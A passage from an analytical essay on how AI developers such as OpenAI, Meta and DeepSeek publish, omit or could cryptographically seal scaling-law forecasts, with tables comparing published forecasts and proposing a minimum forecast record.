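Correlation between the errors makes selection less effective, but only a very strong correlation makes much difference. Even at 0.9, the part of each error specific to one benchmark has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a forecast can still easily be close to the actual score by chance.

One accurate forecast proves little when readers don't know how many the company made. None of this is evidence, however, that OpenAI or Meta chose which forecasts to publish based on how accurate they turned out to be.

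### What have other developers published?

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had predicted the loss of its 7-billion-parameter and 67-billion-parameter models from far smaller runs. It plotted both models against the fitted curve and concluded that small experiments could accurately predict the loss of a model trained with 1,000 times the compute.

DeepSeek's work also shows why a forecast should define its units. The 6ND rule omits the compute that depends on text length, and Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek introduced its own measure to include it. At a given text length, that compute is a larger share of the total for a narrow model than for a wide one, so the choice of measure can change the slope of the curve as well as its position. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 15 don't explain how compute or parameters were counted.

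The table compares five published forecasts.

| Target | When the developer fixed the forecast | Size of the error | Compute | Other forecasts and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Loss: just after the run began. HumanEval: before it ended | Plots only | Only as a fraction of GPT-4's | One miss disclosed, without its size |
| DeepSeek LLM, 7B and 67B (2024) | No date | Plot only | Absolute | No misses reported |
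| Llama 3, 405B (Meta, 2024) | No date | Plot only, described as slightly too low | Absolute | One benchmark plotted |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B (2024) | Backtest | A figure for every benchmark | Can be calculated from parameters and tokens | Eight benchmarks, plus two set aside as noisy |
| Marin's 129-billion-parameter model (2026) | Before launch, in public | Under 1% | Can be calculated from parameters and tokens | The run beat the forecast |

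Research groups gave more detail than the companies did. They have less to lose by being open, and for some of them the forecast was the main result.

A small developer can be open too. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a model with a billion parameters for European languages, and includes a plot of its predicted and actual loss. The developers call the two consistent, but add that more small runs and more compute would have improved the fit. (They fitted the law to validation loss and compared its prediction with training loss. The two are often close when a model sees each text only once, but they aren't the same quantity.)

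### Did OpenAI register its later forecasts?

OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field". The first obvious occasion to do so was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. OpenAI had released only smaller models in the two years after GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*.

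OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest language model. Its section on data and training contains no model size, amount of compute or forecast. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that the model improves on GPT-4's computational efficiency "by more than 10x", but it gives no curve or prediction with that ratio, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI expected the result.

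OpenAI's staff said a little more in a podcast about the run. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations, one of them called predictable test loss a defining feature of the GPT approach. Staff also said that OpenAI's internal codebase was still their best held-out text, and mentioned "very large de-risking runs" before the main one. The company apparently still had what it needed to repeat its GPT-4 loss forecast, but none of the quoted remarks includes a predicted loss or a forecast error.

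The staff also admitted to some surprises. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the same podcast, quotes a team member as saying the model had nuanced abilities that "were not in anyone's bingo card". Some changes the team made during the run also helped more than it had expected. Without numbers, outsiders can't tell how far off the team's expectations were.

Meanwhile, forecasting had become part of OpenAI's internal safety process. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised sustained research on scaling trends for dangerous capabilities. A monthly report to its leadership, its board and an internal advisory group would include forecasts of changes in risk. In one example scenario, updated scaling estimates show that a model will reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are in place.

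Forecasts have a smaller role in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) than in the version it replaced, and they mostly serve as triggers. For example, if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level, the model needs extra safeguards during development. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version "hardly mentions forecasting capabilities" and judged the old one better in this respect.

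At least one such trigger seems to have worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had determined earlier that it might, and had strengthened its internal safeguards in response. That judgement could have come from a scaling law, tests of an unfinished model or experts' opinions. OpenAI's account of the decision doesn't include a predicted score, and the card's section on data and training again has no model size, compute or forecast.

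For GPT-5.6, released between those two models, OpenAI published curves of performance against reasoning effort, which is how much thinking the model does on a problem. The *GPT-5.6* system card fairly presents these curves as a fuller picture than a single score, but they measure a finished model, so they don't test forecasting ability.

None of these accounts mentions a registered forecast for a later model. However, OpenAI planned to register its predictions and didn't say it would publish them, so it may have registered them without outsiders knowing.

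OpenAI may also have found such forecasts less useful as its methods changed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's smaller training compute largely to a decision to prioritise post-training, which had better returns at the time. A forecast based on pre-training compute would have missed much of the gain from post-training. This is a good reason to develop other kinds of forecast, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published no loss forecast for GPT-4.5, which it built specifically to scale up pre-training.

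### Do the reasons for secrecy explain the gaps?

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding technical details. Competition explains some of the omissions well, because a rival that knew GPT-4's size, compute and data could copy OpenAI's decisions without paying for the experiments behind them. Even the fitted constants could help a rival by showing how quickly a training recipe improves with more compute.

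But competition doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the forecast errors. It had already published the GPT-4 plots with compute shown as a fraction of the final run's. Rivals would have learned little about how to build the model from five more plots on the same scale, or from one error percentage in place of each, and even less from a count of the forecasts OpenAI had made.

OpenAI has also become less secretive about loss. It could have put a predicted loss beside each of the final losses it published in late 2026, which included GPT-4.5's. This might have revealed how well the company can plan its runs, which investors and rivals would like to know, but the final losses probably revealed more. (Age matters here. A loss that was sensitive when GPT-4.5 came out may not have been by late 2026.)

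Safety is a good reason to withhold some forecasts. If a company expects its next model to be able to design a dangerous virus, publishing the details could attract people who want to steal or misuse the model, and it might encourage rivals to hurry. This argument applies much less to the forecasts OpenAI and Meta have made public, which cover performance on short Python exercises and school science questions.

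A third explanation is that developers make these forecasts as engineering checks. OpenAI writes that it tested its predictions against the final GPT-4 run to increase confidence in its training. An engineer checking whether a run is going as expected doesn't need to register the forecast or cover a representative set of benchmarks. This is the most innocent explanation for the missing dates and lists, and it may well be the main one for companies whose forecasts were by-products of training.

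Developers may make forecasts to check their training runs rather than to test forecasting accuracy, but that doesn't explain why they leave out the numbers. An engineer checking a run has to decide how far the loss can be from the prediction before something is wrong, so the prediction and the error must exist somewhere. This explanation also weakens the published claim, because one forecast that was never designed as a test of accuracy is little evidence of accuracy.

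Another reason may be that a failed public forecast embarrasses a company, while a successful one gains it little. This could affect the record even if no company hides anything, because companies could simply stop publishing forecasts.

### Could a developer seal its forecasts?

A developer can prove that it made a forecast before training without revealing the forecast until later. It writes the forecast in a file, adds a long random string and runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. There is no practical way to work backwards from the code or to find another file that produces it. The developer publishes the code before training starts and the file after the model's release. Anyone can then run the file through the same function and check that the codes match.

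The random string is necessary because forecasts are easy to guess. If the file contained only a predicted loss to three decimal places, a rival could compute the code for every loss from 0.000 to 9.999 and find the match in under a second.

Sealing forecasts doesn't by itself stop a company from choosing which ones to reveal. It could publish codes for fifty files, each with a different prediction, and later open only the one that came true. To prevent this, the company should put all its forecasts for a run in one numbered file, publish the number of forecasts along with the code, and accept that readers will count any unopened forecast as a miss.

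Publishing a code might also reveal that a large run is about to begin. A company could avoid this by publishing one code every month, including months when the file contains no forecasts. (It would then have to put the number of forecasts inside the file and open every file eventually.)

The code also can't show that the developer measured the result honestly, or that training hadn't already started. Someone outside the company has to see internal records to check those things. OpenAI set a precedent by giving METR seven days of access to an early version of GPT-4.5 and sharing some of its internal test results. METR's own quick experiments gave results that seemed in line with OpenAI's, and METR called verifying developers' internal results a promising direction. Checking a dated list of predictions would be much easier than testing a model.

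Promises of outside checks aren't always reliable. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI wrote that independent third parties would audit its risk evaluations, and the LessWrong reviewer accuses the company of ignoring that commitment. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI decides when third-party evaluation is warranted, and it can redact what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety. A hash published in advance doesn't depend on the company's later cooperation, because everyone can see if the company never releases the file.

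European regulators may eventually receive some of these forecasts. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal that the European Commission is discussing with the signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers would have to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of them has reached so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of the framework the company maintains for the EU code, defines such tiers but gives no dates for reaching them.

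The Commission is also considering aggregate forecasts for the whole industry. These would protect each company's secrets and could help governments plan, but they would hide individual errors. Suppose five companies each forecast that they will reach the next tier in 24 months. Four are right and the fifth gets there in 6. The average actual time is 20.4 months, so the combined forecast looks only slightly wrong, although one company had 18 months less to prepare than it expected.

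### A minimum record

Li and colleagues propose a checklist for scaling-law papers that covers the formula, the training runs, the measurements and the fitting method. To check a forecast, a reader also needs to know what else the developer tried and when it made the forecast. The table sets out a minimum record.

| Entry | What it prevents | When to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the forecast, and how much of the target run was complete | Using the run's own results | Before the run, with the hash |
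| Numbered list of all forecasts for the run | Showing only the successes | The count before the run, the list after it |
| Exact test: metric, held-out text or benchmark version, prompts, and which checkpoint counts | Switching to an easier test | After the run |
| Predicted value and a range | Calling any result close | After the run |
| All ladder runs, including dropped ones, with their compute as a fraction of the target's and the number of settings tried | Picking runs that give the right answer | After the run, or to a third party only |
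| Formula, fitting method and alternatives tried | Picking a formula that gives the right answer | After the run, or to a third party only |
| Dated list of recipe changes during the run | Confusing the effect of a change with a forecasting error | After the run, or to a third party only |
| Result and numerical error for every forecast on the list | Leaving readers to judge from a plot | After the run |

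The developer would write everything except the recipe changes and the results before the run, and seal it.

The entries most likely to contain trade secrets are the ones a company might show only to a third party. It would lose very little by publishing the rest. For GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to add seven forecast errors (one for the loss and one for each group of HumanEval problems), the exact dates, a range for each forecast and a list of anything else it had tried to predict. It wouldn't have had to reveal the model's size or its compute.

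Developers who forecast dangerous capabilities also need to count errors in both directions. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, includes a commitment to use scaling laws to forecast how much training compute a model would need to exceed certain benchmark scores. This format is good because it gives a clear number. The forecast is wrong if a model exceeds those scores with less compute than predicted, or if it uses more compute than predicted and still doesn't exceed them. The first kind of error is more dangerous, but leaving out the second would make the forecasts look better than they were.

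The record also has to allow corrections, as OpenAI already does for test results. The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log, which includes a correction to the model's health benchmark scores after OpenAI found a mistake in how it ran the test. A developer that finds a similar mistake in a forecast should add the corrected version with its own date and leave the original in place.

With such a record, readers could measure a company's accuracy instead of guessing it from the company's best result. In the example with twelve benchmarks, the full list of errors would let them estimate the standard deviation, which is 7 points, to within about 1.4 points.
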